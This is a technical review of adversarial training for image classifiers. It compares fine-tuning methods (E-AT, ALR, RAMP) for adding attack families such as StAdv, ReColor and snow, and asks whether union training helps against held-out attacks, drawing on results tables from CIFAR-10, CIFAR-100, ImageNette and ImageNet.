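Yes, a few epochs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished network) can add a new attack family, at least for pixel noise, StAdv and ReColor. The fine-tuning has to include the old attacks too, because training on the new attack alone quickly removes much of the network's earlier robustness. There is far less evidence for snow, and even less for fog.

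### Fine-tuning weighted by error

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, took CIFAR-10 networks that resisted one norm and made them resist all three in three epochs. Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), is a form of alternating training that uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. For each batch, it picks norm p with probability

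$$P(p) = \frac{e_p}{e_1 + e_\infty}$$

where $e_p$ is a running average of the share of training images that the network gets wrong under attack p. The program updates this average only on batches that it attacks with p anyway, so the weighting needs no extra attacks.

Suppose a network has 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise and 7.7% under ℓ1 noise. The errors are 51.9% and 92.3%. E-AT chooses attacks in proportion to their errors, so it uses the ℓ1 attack on 64% of batches. As ℓ1 accuracy approaches ℓ∞ accuracy, the split moves toward half and half.

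E-AT can leave out ℓ2 noise because of a property of linear classifiers. If such a classifier resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise separately, it also resists every affine mixture of the two, as in Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3. These mixtures include all ℓ2 noise up to a size of about

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}$$

which is 0.61 for an ℓ1 budget of 12 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The usual ℓ2 test budget is only 0.5. Neural networks are not linear, but ℓ2 accuracy rose in the experiments as the argument predicts.

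The table shows a ResNet-18 before and after three epochs of fine-tuning with different methods. Accuracies are in percent:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| Max | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| Average | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
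| Alternating (random) | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

Eight minutes of E-AT fine-tuning raised union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, almost the same as the 42.4% from full E-AT training. Max training from scratch did slightly better, at 44.0%. The fine-tuning methods differed little in accuracy, so the main advantage of E-AT is its speed.

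Short fine-tuning is also practical for very large networks. It raised the union accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 51.2%, the best result reported up to then, but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7%. The starting network has to be robust already. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ordinary network in the same way, its robustness and clean accuracy were both poor.

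They also fine-tuned the WideResNet on ℓ1 noise alone. Its ℓ1 accuracy reached 70.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell to 33.9%, about half its value three epochs earlier.

### Forgetting the old attack

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) extends fine-tuning to attacks that become known one at a time. The developer trains a network on the first attack, deploys it, and fine-tunes it whenever a new attack appears, a process Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues call continual robust training. The network should have some resistance to attacks it has not trained on, and should recover good robustness to all known attacks within a set period.

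In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, a WideResNet trained on ℓ2 noise had 69.7% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut that accuracy to 45.45%.

A second experiment, which started with ℓ∞ noise, suggests that much of the loss was avoidable, though some might be unavoidable because one network has to handle both attack families. Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.4% to 31.1%. Error-weighted fine-tuning on both attacks lowered it only to 44.8%, and accuracy under StAdv was 54.2%, compared with 55.9% after fine-tuning on StAdv alone.

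A developer who has the code for the old attack can easily use it again to make new attacked images at any time, without having to store old ones.

### A bound on the gap between two attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tried to reduce forgetting by limiting how far an attack can move the network's outputs. Let f(x) be the list of class scores for image x, and let $r_k(x)$ be the furthest that attack family k can move it:

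$$r_k(x) = \max_{\delta \in S_k} \lVert f(A_k(x,\delta)) - f(x) \rVert_2$$

If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the expected losses under two families, and $F_1$ is the larger, then with probability at least 1 − ρ over a random sample of n images,

$$F_1 - F_2 \le M_1\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\bigr) + D, \qquad D = M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

$M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. The proof has three steps.

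1. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the average gap on the sample is probably close to the true gap. D allows for the difference and shrinks as n grows.
2. For each image, the two losses differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the two attacked outputs.
3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the distance from the first attacked output to the clean output plus the distance from there to the second, or $r_1(x) + r_2(x)$.

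(The published D seems to be too small by a factor of two, because the difference between two losses can be negative as well as positive. This does not affect the argument.)

The bound can be very loose. For the cross-entropy loss, $M_1$ is about 1.4. If noise moves the scores by 1 on average and fog by 2, the bound allows a gap of 4.2. At a loss of 4.2, the network gives the correct label a probability of only 1.5%. The theorem also applies only to losses that are bounded and change gradually. Cross-entropy has no upper limit unless the scores are bounded, and the error rate jumps whenever the predicted label changes.

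Another limitation is that the bound compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a change between the networks before and after fine-tuning, so the bound relates to forgetting only indirectly. If the fine-tuned network has a low loss under the new attack and neither attack can move its outputs far, its loss under the old attack cannot be very high.

### The penalty on output changes

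Adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR) adds the average output change to the training loss:

$$\text{loss under attack } k \; + \; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_k(x_i)$$

where m is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The "ℓ2" refers to the distance between outputs, so ALR works with any attack family that a program can optimize. To estimate $r_k$, the program takes one step of the attack with the output distance as its target instead of the loss. ALR resembles the TRADES penalty but measures the output change in another way.

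The penalty has to be used with the ordinary loss, because a network that gave every image the same scores would have no output change but would be useless.

These are the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for ℓ2 noise followed by StAdv. In the rows with a penalty, it was applied during both initial training and fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Penalty | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
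| None | No | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | – |
| None | Yes | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | – |
| StAdv only | No | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 41.05 |
| StAdv only | Yes | 87.24 | 62.22 | 61.50 | 55.04 |
| Both, error-weighted | No | 84.70 | 57.88 | 54.27 | 48.13 |
| Both, error-weighted | Yes | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 55.83 |
| Both, max | No | 83.73 | 57.07 | 58.67 | 51.32 |

With the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy by 7.6 points instead of 24.3, and the network also became more accurate on clean images and under StAdv. Part of the benefit must come from the better starting point, because the network trained with the penalty already had 48% accuracy under StAdv and fine-tuning had less to change.

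Measurements during fine-tuning fit the theory fairly well. The gap between union loss and clean loss tracked the output changes. The penalty made both smaller, though both still grew as fine-tuning went on. The union loss rose without the penalty and fell with it.

The penalty reduces forgetting over a longer series of attacks but does not prevent it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues added ℓ∞ noise and then ReColor after StAdv, fine-tuning only on the newest attack each time. StAdv accuracy fell from 54.5% to 11.2% and then 3.9% without the penalty, and from 61.5% to 47.3% and then 25.8% with it. Final union accuracy over the four families was 2.5% without the penalty and 19.2% with it. Combining the penalty with error-weighted fine-tuning on all known attacks gave 34.9%, so continuing to train on the old attacks matters more than the penalty in a long series.

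Using random noise instead of an attack to estimate how far the outputs move takes less compute. It helped in initial training but generally lowered union accuracy in fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

On CIFAR-10, error-weighted fine-tuning with the penalty averaged 58.9% accuracy over the four families, while networks trained on all four from scratch averaged at most 54.5%. The whole series took 26.9 hours, less than half the time of max training from scratch. But Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues found that training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

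The union accuracies show how much depends on the first attack. Each network in the table ended up training on ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, StAdv and ReColor, with ten epochs of fine-tuning per new attack:

| Data set | First attack | Max, from scratch | Max, fine-tuned | Error-weighted, fine-tuned | Error-weighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 |
| | ℓ∞ | 37.4 | 41.5 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
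| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 18.7 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| | ℓ∞ | 19.2 | 18.6 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 55.3 | 41.4 | 36.3 | 42.6 |
| | ℓ∞ | 55.3 | 54.2 | 50.6 | 52.0 |

Starting with ℓ∞ noise gave better results than starting with ℓ2 noise in every case. After an ℓ∞ start, plain max fine-tuning came within about one point of max training from scratch on the two harder data sets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and beat it by four points on CIFAR-10. Training from scratch therefore has a large advantage on the harder data sets mainly when the first attack was a poor choice.

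The penalty's effect also depends on which attack the model was first trained against. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, it raised union accuracy by five to six points after ℓ2 training but by less than two after ℓ∞ training. On CIFAR-100, it lowered union accuracy by 2.5 points after ℓ2 training and made almost no difference after ℓ∞ training. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues suspect that robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve on CIFAR-100, where even clean accuracy is only around 60%.

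The results don't show which attack a developer should train against first if they expect to add fog or snow later. If a network was trained on a norm that is a poor starting point, it may be worth replacing the network before adding weather attacks.

### Adding optimized snow

The closest test of adding a weather attack uses the intensity-only Snow attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested ImageNette networks on 144 combinations of a first and a new attack, drawn from 12 attacks that included ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise and Snow but not Fog. They trained the networks on the first attack without a penalty, then fine-tuned them on both attacks using error-weighted sampling, with and without ALR.

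Across the 144 attack pairs, the penalty usually improved union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, but had no consistent effect on robustness to the first attack. For ℓ2 noise followed by Snow, it raised union accuracy by 7.85 points, but this is one of the largest gains the paper highlights and is not typical.

The results for these pairs are differences in accuracy between fine-tuning with and without the penalty, so it is hard to tell how good the resulting networks are. A gain of 7.85 points could take a network from 40% to 48% or from 75% to 83%. The gain also does not measure how much ℓ2 robustness the network lost when it learned to handle snow.

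The accuracies before fine-tuning raise a further problem. These are the ImageNette networks that trained on one attack without a penalty, in percent:

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 90.0 | 84.0 | 7.6 | 89.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 84.5 | 81.7 | 58.4 | 83.3 |
| Snow | 87.7 | 71.6 | 0.1 | 62.9 |

On ImageNette, the Snow attack hardly affected the two noise-trained networks but lowered the Snow-trained network's accuracy by 25 points. Adversarial training should have the opposite effect, and the paper does not explain the result. On CIFAR-10, the Snow-trained network did better under Snow, as expected, with 92.0% accuracy compared with 24.6% for the ℓ2-trained network. The ImageNette tests may have used different snow settings for different networks, or the attack may have failed on some of them.

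If the 89.3% figure is right, the ℓ2-trained network needed almost no extra training against snow, and its union accuracy was at least 73% before fine-tuning. The 7.85 points may then mostly reflect damage that the penalty prevented. If the figure is wrong, the fine-tuned networks' Snow results may also be unreliable. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for using ALR to add robustness to weather attacks.

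The 2025 bandit study by Wang, Wei and colleagues gives better evidence that fine-tuning can add robustness to weather-like attacks, since retraining made their SVHN network much more resistant to snow, fog and blur. But they trained on all 21 attacks together, so they did not test adding fog or snow after the other attacks.

### Aligning outputs across norms

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) addresses the same forgetting by tying the model's outputs under the new attack to its outputs under the old one. Jiang and Singh found that an ℓ∞-trained network loses much of its ℓ∞ robustness after one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 noise, and that it also loses a significant amount with E-AT.

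RAMP first picks the two norms that are hardest to resist, based on how well a network trained against each norm performs under attacks in that norm. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets, these are ℓ1 and ℓ∞. If the network already resists ℓ∞ noise, RAMP then trains on each batch as follows.

1. Attack every image once with ℓ∞ noise and once with ℓ1 noise.
2. Find the images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.
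3. For those images, add a penalty for the difference between the predicted class probabilities under the two attacks.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. ALR pulls attacked outputs toward the clean output, whether or not the network classifies the attacked image correctly. RAMP pulls the ℓ1 output toward the ℓ∞ output only where the ℓ∞ output is correct, which avoids reinforcing wrong ℓ∞ predictions. RAMP needs two attacks per batch, so it uses about twice as much attack compute as E-AT.

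A separate part of RAMP is meant to preserve clean accuracy. It compares the weight updates from ordinary and adversarial training layer by layer and adds the useful parts of the ordinary update to the adversarial one.

Jiang and Singh report union accuracies of up to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and 29.7% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 51.2% and 26.7% for the best E-AT networks of 2022. Some of the difference may come from the choice of starting networks. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 44.6%, barely above the 44.0% that Croce and Hein measured for max training.

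RAMP is a method for the three norms, and nobody appears to have used it to train a network on fog or snow. Its penalty does not depend on a norm, since it uses only the network's outputs under two attacks. A developer could therefore pair noise with fog, but the two disturb an image so differently that matching the network's outputs on them might reduce accuracy more than matching its outputs on two kinds of noise.

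### When only a few attacked images exist

E-AT, ALR and RAMP all assume that the developer can run the new attack at will, but after a real incident the developer may have only a handful of the attacker's images. A few foggy images, for example, would not be enough to run these methods, because the developer would first need a renderer that can produce the same kind of fog. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for training on only a few examples of each new attack.

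## Does union training help against attack families left out of it?

Union training usually helps only a little against attack families left out of it, and adding a family to training can reduce robustness to them. Union-trained networks and networks trained on a single family both resist held-out families far better than undefended networks do, but single-family training takes a fraction of the compute. A fair comparison is therefore between a union-trained network and the best single-family network that the same compute could have produced.

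Few studies match compute exactly. Most compare networks of the same size trained for the same number of epochs, which favors max and average training because they use more compute per epoch. The unions in these experiments consist of pixel noise, StAdv and ReColor. None include fog or snow, which are used as held-out tests. Snow is also used as the sole training attack.

### ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise together

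In 2020, Kang and colleagues trained ImageNet-100 networks with max training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise and tested them on six other families: ℓ1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The table gives mUAR, the mean of the six UAR scores. An ordinary network scores 14.0.

| ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ alone | ℓ2 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 600 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
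| 4 | 1,200 | 42.3 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| 8 | 2,400 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
| 16 | 4,800 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

The advantage of union training depends on the baseline. The best union-trained network is 36.9 points ahead of the ordinary network and 8.6 points ahead of the best ℓ∞-trained one, but only 0.2 points ahead of the best ℓ2-trained one, which needed half the compute. The union-trained network also has lower clean accuracy than the best ℓ2-trained one (68.4% compared with 76.8%). Kang and colleagues therefore recommend plain ℓ2 training as the baseline for their benchmark.

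This union tested the idea only weakly, because the ℓ∞ attack seems to have had little influence on training. With budgets of 8 and 2,400, the union-trained network has a UAR of 80.0 against ℓ∞ noise, almost the same as the 79.6 for the network trained on ℓ2 noise alone. A union of less similar families might give a different result.

The table also shows the danger of tuning a defense only against its own training attack. Raising the ℓ∞ budget from 8 to 16 improved the ℓ∞-trained network's UAR against ℓ∞ noise from 82.6 to 89.1, but lowered its mUAR from 42.2 to 37.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that strong ℓ∞ training fits the network to ℓ∞ noise at the expense of everything else. ℓ2 training showed almost no such decline.

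### Held-out fog and snow

ℓ2 training substantially improved robustness to five of the six held-out families. The exception was Fog. Adding ℓ∞ noise probably did not change this, because a lead of 0.2 points in mUAR amounts to only about one UAR point over all six families. A large gain on Fog would have required large losses on the others. The result also fits the evidence on fixed fog, where noise training lowered accuracy in the experiments of both Yin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

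Training on more varied images, without adversarial attacks, helped more with fog. AugMix, which randomly combines ordinary image transformations, raised a ResNet-50's UAR from 15.8 to 28.6 for Fog and from 11.9 to 24.7 for Snow, and slightly increased its clean accuracy. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its UAR for Fog from 14.1 to 26.2. Neither method can replace adversarial training, since the AugMix network has an mUAR of only 23.2 and a UAR of 6.1 against ℓ∞ noise.

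Training on norm-bounded noise also improves accuracy against optimized snow. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50 models on the full ImageNet against their intensity-only Snow attack. Accuracy was 0.1% for an ordinary model, 15.6% for one trained on ℓ∞ noise and 15.4% for one trained on ℓ2 noise. Two newer architectures did about twice as well after ℓ∞ training at half the budget, with 30.2% for ConvNeXt-base and 27.1% for ViT-base. A developer concerned about unforeseen snow might therefore gain more from a newer architecture than from training on a second norm.

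### The learned noise generator

The largest reported benefit of union training against held-out attack families comes from the noise generator of Madaan and colleagues. The generator learns to produce training noise that makes the classifier more robust to a union of norms, whereas an attacker produces noise that makes the classifier err.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested such a network on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. Their main text says that UA2, the average accuracy under eight held-out attacks, rose from 21.4% for the best single-norm baseline to 51.1%. But their own tables list better single-norm networks:

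| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 7.4 |
| ℓ2, listed budget 2 | 95.5 | 21.4 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 86.5 | 39.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 1 | 82.3 | 45.8 |
| Noise generator | 88.9 | 51.1 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5, generated images | 95.2 | 51.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4/255, generated images | 92.4 | 51.5 |

The 21.4% is the score of an ℓ2-trained network with a listed budget of 2. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as the ordinary network's, so the attack it trained on was probably much weaker than the listed budget suggests. The gain over the ℓ∞-trained network in the same appendix table, which scores 39.8%, is 11.3 points, as the appendix reports. The gain over the ℓ2-trained network that scores 45.8% is 5.3 points.

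A gain of five points is still worthwhile, especially because the noise-generator network also has higher clean accuracy than either of those two. However, the last two rows show that single-norm training can do equally well with more data. The networks in those rows trained on 50 million images generated by a diffusion model, a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10 contains, and they have much better clean accuracy.

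The noise-generator network on MultiRobustBench was also trained on extra data. If Kaufmann and colleagues tested the same network, some of its lead over the networks trained without extra data comes from that data. They also do not compare it with a generator trained for a single norm or with plain max training, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from using several norms.

### Unions with StAdv, tested on ReColor

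*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison, because it trains the same architecture on one, two or three attack families and tests every network on the same attacks. The table shows the percentage accuracy under ReColor of networks that never trained on it. All the networks trained on unions used max training from scratch.

| Trained on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
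|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 44.9 | 22.5 | 49.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 62.5 | 33.2 | 71.6 |
| ℓ2 and StAdv | 43.1 | 17.8 | 27.6 |
| ℓ∞ and StAdv | 64.2 | 30.5 | 72.8 |
| ℓ2, StAdv and ℓ∞ | 55.9 | 30.4 | 67.3 |

Training on ℓ∞ noise alone beats training on the three-family union by three to seven points on all three data sets, and it takes far less compute. Average training on the same three families does no better than ℓ∞ training either. Adding StAdv to ℓ2 training lowers accuracy under ReColor on every data set, by almost 22 points on ImageNette. Adding it to ℓ∞ training changes accuracy by less than three points in either direction.

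The union still gave some protection against a bad choice to a developer who doesn't know which attack will come next, and so doesn't know which single family to train on. Training on ℓ2 noise alone would have left the model 8 to 18 points behind the three-family union, although training on ℓ∞ noise alone would have worked better than the union.

The results are more mixed when ℓ2 noise is the held-out family. Max training on ℓ∞ noise, StAdv and ReColor gave 60.7% on CIFAR-10, 33.9% on CIFAR-100 and 78.0% on ImageNette, all within two points of ℓ∞ training alone. Average training on those three families beat ℓ∞ training by almost five points on ImageNette, but was two to five points worse on the other two data sets.

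### Fine-tuning and the output penalty

Adding StAdv to an already trained network can help against one held-out family and hurt against another. When Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues used max fine-tuning to add StAdv to their ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under ReColor rose from 44.94% to 49.03%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ noise fell from 28.41% to 12.51%. The network trained on both families from scratch showed the loss but not the gain. The loss may have occurred because resistance to ℓ∞ noise was a by-product of resistance to ℓ2 noise, which the fine-tuning also reduced.

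The penalty on output changes, ALR, was much more effective than a second family:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 91.2 | 28.4 | 44.9 |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 89.4 | 34.0 | 65.5 |
| ℓ2, then max fine-tuning with StAdv | 83.7 | 12.5 | 49.0 |
| ℓ2 and StAdv, max from scratch | 86.2 | 11.2 | 43.1 |
| ℓ2, then StAdv only, both with penalty | 87.2 | 21.4 | 70.9 |

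The network trained with the penalty on ℓ2 noise alone beats both networks trained on unions without the penalty on both held-out families, and it has better clean accuracy. Training takes roughly the same amount of compute. ℓ2 training followed by max fine-tuning took about 12.7 hours, while the paper gives two different times for training with the penalty, 11.2 and 17.2 hours.

The last row shows that a second family and the penalty can work together against ReColor. But fine-tuning on StAdv again reduced accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, this time from 34.0% to 21.4%.

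The penalty's benefit depends on the dataset and the training attack. For ℓ2-trained networks, it raised accuracy under held-out ℓ∞ noise from 7.7% to 25.2% on ImageNette and from 14.3% to 19.8% on CIFAR-100. For an ℓ∞-trained network on ImageNette, it raised accuracy under ReColor by two points but lowered accuracy under ℓ2 noise by almost six. On CIFAR-100, the ℓ∞-trained network became slightly worse under both ReColor and ℓ2 noise.

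### Variation regularization

A similar penalty, variation regularization, compares two attacked versions of an image with each other instead of comparing one with the clean image. In the same notation as for ALR, the penalty for each image is

$$v_k(x) = \max_{\delta,\delta' \in S_k} \lVert f(A_k(x,\delta)) - f(A_k(x,\delta')) \rVert_2$$

ALR uses $r_k(x)$, the largest distance between an attacked output and the clean output. The two quantities are closely related:

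$$r_k(x) \le v_k(x) \le 2\,r_k(x)$$

The left inequality holds because the clean image is one of the allowed versions. The right inequality follows from the triangle inequality, as in the bound on the gap between two attacks. Limiting either quantity therefore limits the other.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues compared the penalties in separate CIFAR-10 experiments with 12 attacks: ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, StAdv, ReColor and the eight attacks in UA2. A third penalty uses random uniform noise instead of an attack. The averages and union accuracies cover all 12 attacks, including the one used in training. The baselines differ from those in the fine-tuning experiments, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

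| Trained on | Penalty | Clean | Snow | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.1 | 24.6 | 44.3 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | Variation | 90.0 | 29.1 | 48.9 | 5.4 |
| ℓ2 | ALR | 89.6 | 28.7 | 48.9 | 5.9 |
| ℓ2 | Random noise | 88.3 | 26.7 | 49.2 | 6.2 |
| ℓ∞ | None | 85.5 | 36.8 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| ℓ∞ | Variation | 82.6 | 39.2 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
| ℓ∞ | ALR | 83.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 5.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Random noise | 78.0 | 33.4 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

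Variation regularization and ALR give nearly the same results, as expected from the inequalities. Both improve accuracy under held-out Snow by one to five points here, but when the researchers trained on other attacks, the penalties often lowered it.

Union accuracy remains very low in every row. An attacker who can choose among the 12 attacks for each image fools even the best of these networks on more than 90% of images, even if the network's average accuracy looks respectable.

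### Training on snow alone

The same series includes networks trained without a penalty on each of the 12 attacks. It shows which kinds of robustness carry over to snow and whether snow training protects against anything else. Accuracies are in percent:

| Trained on | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColor | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 70.0 | 29.4 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 24.6 |
| ℓ∞ | 59.4 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 36.8 |
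| StAdv | 5.5 | 0.1 | 56.2 | 5.7 | 57.8 |
| Elastic | 1.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 53.7 |
| Snow | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 92.0 |

Training on snow gives essentially no protection against noise. A developer who trains on weather and also wants resistance to pixel noise has to include noise in the union.

Noise training gives some protection against snow, but training on StAdv or Elastic gives considerably more. Adding StAdv to noise training might therefore improve robustness to held-out snow, even though it did little for robustness to ReColor. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues report no Snow accuracies for their unions with StAdv, so this remains untested in their work.

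The Snow attack may be too easy on CIFAR-10 for a network to learn much from it. The snow-trained network is almost as accurate under Snow as on clean images (95.9%), so it evidently learned to handle the flakes while still relying on features that make it vulnerable to noise. Training against a stronger snow attack might carry over better to other attacks.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of combining many families, a developer can train on one very broad family. Perceptual adversarial training, which *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* introduced in 2020, allows any change that keeps the attacked image within a certain perceptual distance of the original. If φ(x) stands for the suitably scaled internal activations of an image classifier, the family is

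$$\{\,x' : \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

The distance is meant to approximate how different two images look to a person. The hope is that this set contains some noise, warps and color changes, so that the network learns to resist all of them without a separate attack for each.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100:

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
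|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7 | 3.2 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 79.7 | 17.5 |
| ℓ2 noise | 71.6 | 25.0 |
| Perceptual | 75.0 | 26.2 |
| Perceptual, with variation regularization | 69.4 | 29.5 |

The gain over the best single-norm network is again smaller than the main text reports. The main text gives that network's UA2 as 22.6, which would make the gain 3.6 points, but the appendix table lists 25.0, which makes it 1.2 points. Perceptual training still keeps clean accuracy more than three points higher than ℓ2 training does.

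Variation regularization raises UA2 by another 3.3 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Kaufmann and colleagues did not add it to ℓ2 training in this comparison, so the table cannot show whether the combined gain depends on perceptual training.

### PixMix and better networks

PixMix mixes training images with fractals and other intricate pictures, without attacking the network. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with TRADES training on ℓ∞ noise on CIFAR-10:

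| ℓ∞ budget | PixMix | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | No | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| 4/255 | Yes | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| 8/255 | No | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| 8/255 | Yes | 87.1 | 47.4 |

PixMix raised UA2 by six to eight points and clean accuracy by two to three. On a smaller network without adversarial training, it gave a UA2 of only 15.0, so most of the robustness came from training against the ℓ∞ attack. The best combination of PixMix and adversarial training is less than four points behind the noise generator, although it trains on a single attack family. PixMix also requires no extra attack steps, so it is a strong competitor at equal compute.

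Changing the network can have a larger effect than any of these methods. On the full ImageNet, ViT-base trained on ℓ∞ noise has a UA2 of 25.8, compared with 13.9 for the best ResNet-50. DINOv2 scores 27.7 without adversarial training, but that score may be too high, because the model's apparent resistance to ℓ∞ noise disappeared under a stronger attack.

### Averaged networks and fixed corruptions

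Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, tested whether union training helps against fixed corruptions. Their method, Generalist, trains one network per task, such as classifying clean images, resisting ℓ∞ noise or resisting ℓ2 noise. All the networks have the same architecture. After every training step, the program updates a shared network with weights $\theta_g$ from the weights $\theta_a$ of the separate ones:

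$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001 \sum_a \gamma_a \theta_a$$

The factors $\gamma_a$ add up to 1 and change during training. For the first 75 of 120 epochs, the separate networks train independently. After that, the program resets them to the shared weights every five epochs to keep them from drifting too far apart. The developer keeps only the shared network, which is no larger than an ordinary one.

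The test set is CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, at the highest severity. Neither Generalist nor the methods it competes with trained on these corruptions. The accuracies are in percent:

| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, average training | 74.0 | 76.2 |
| Generalist, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Generalist, clean and ℓ∞ | 77.7 | 79.3 |
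| Generalist, clean, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 77.8 | 79.6 |

Average training on two norms was slightly worse than ℓ∞ training on the small network and slightly better on the large one. Generalist did better on both networks, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the number of attack families. Its version with clean images and ℓ∞ noise beat the version with two norms, even though a clean image needs no attack and so takes far less compute. Adding ℓ2 noise to the version with clean images gained at most 0.4 points.

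Wang, Mo and colleagues attribute the three-task version's success to having more separate networks, but the table suggests that most of that success comes from the network trained on clean images.

Three other methods that train on several norms did badly. With a ResNet-18, MSD scored 45.8%, E-AT 36.8% and RAMP 53.9%, all more than 20 points below ℓ∞ training. These results look doubtful and should not count as evidence that training on several norms ruins robustness to corruptions. On CIFAR-10-P, a related test with gradually changing images, MSD scored 48.0% with a ResNet-18 and 85.8% with a WideResNet, an implausibly large difference between two architectures.

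CIFAR-10-C includes fog and snow, but Wang, Mo and colleagues report only the average over all corruptions. An improvement of one to five points in that average could hide a loss of accuracy in fog, where earlier noise-trained networks did especially badly.
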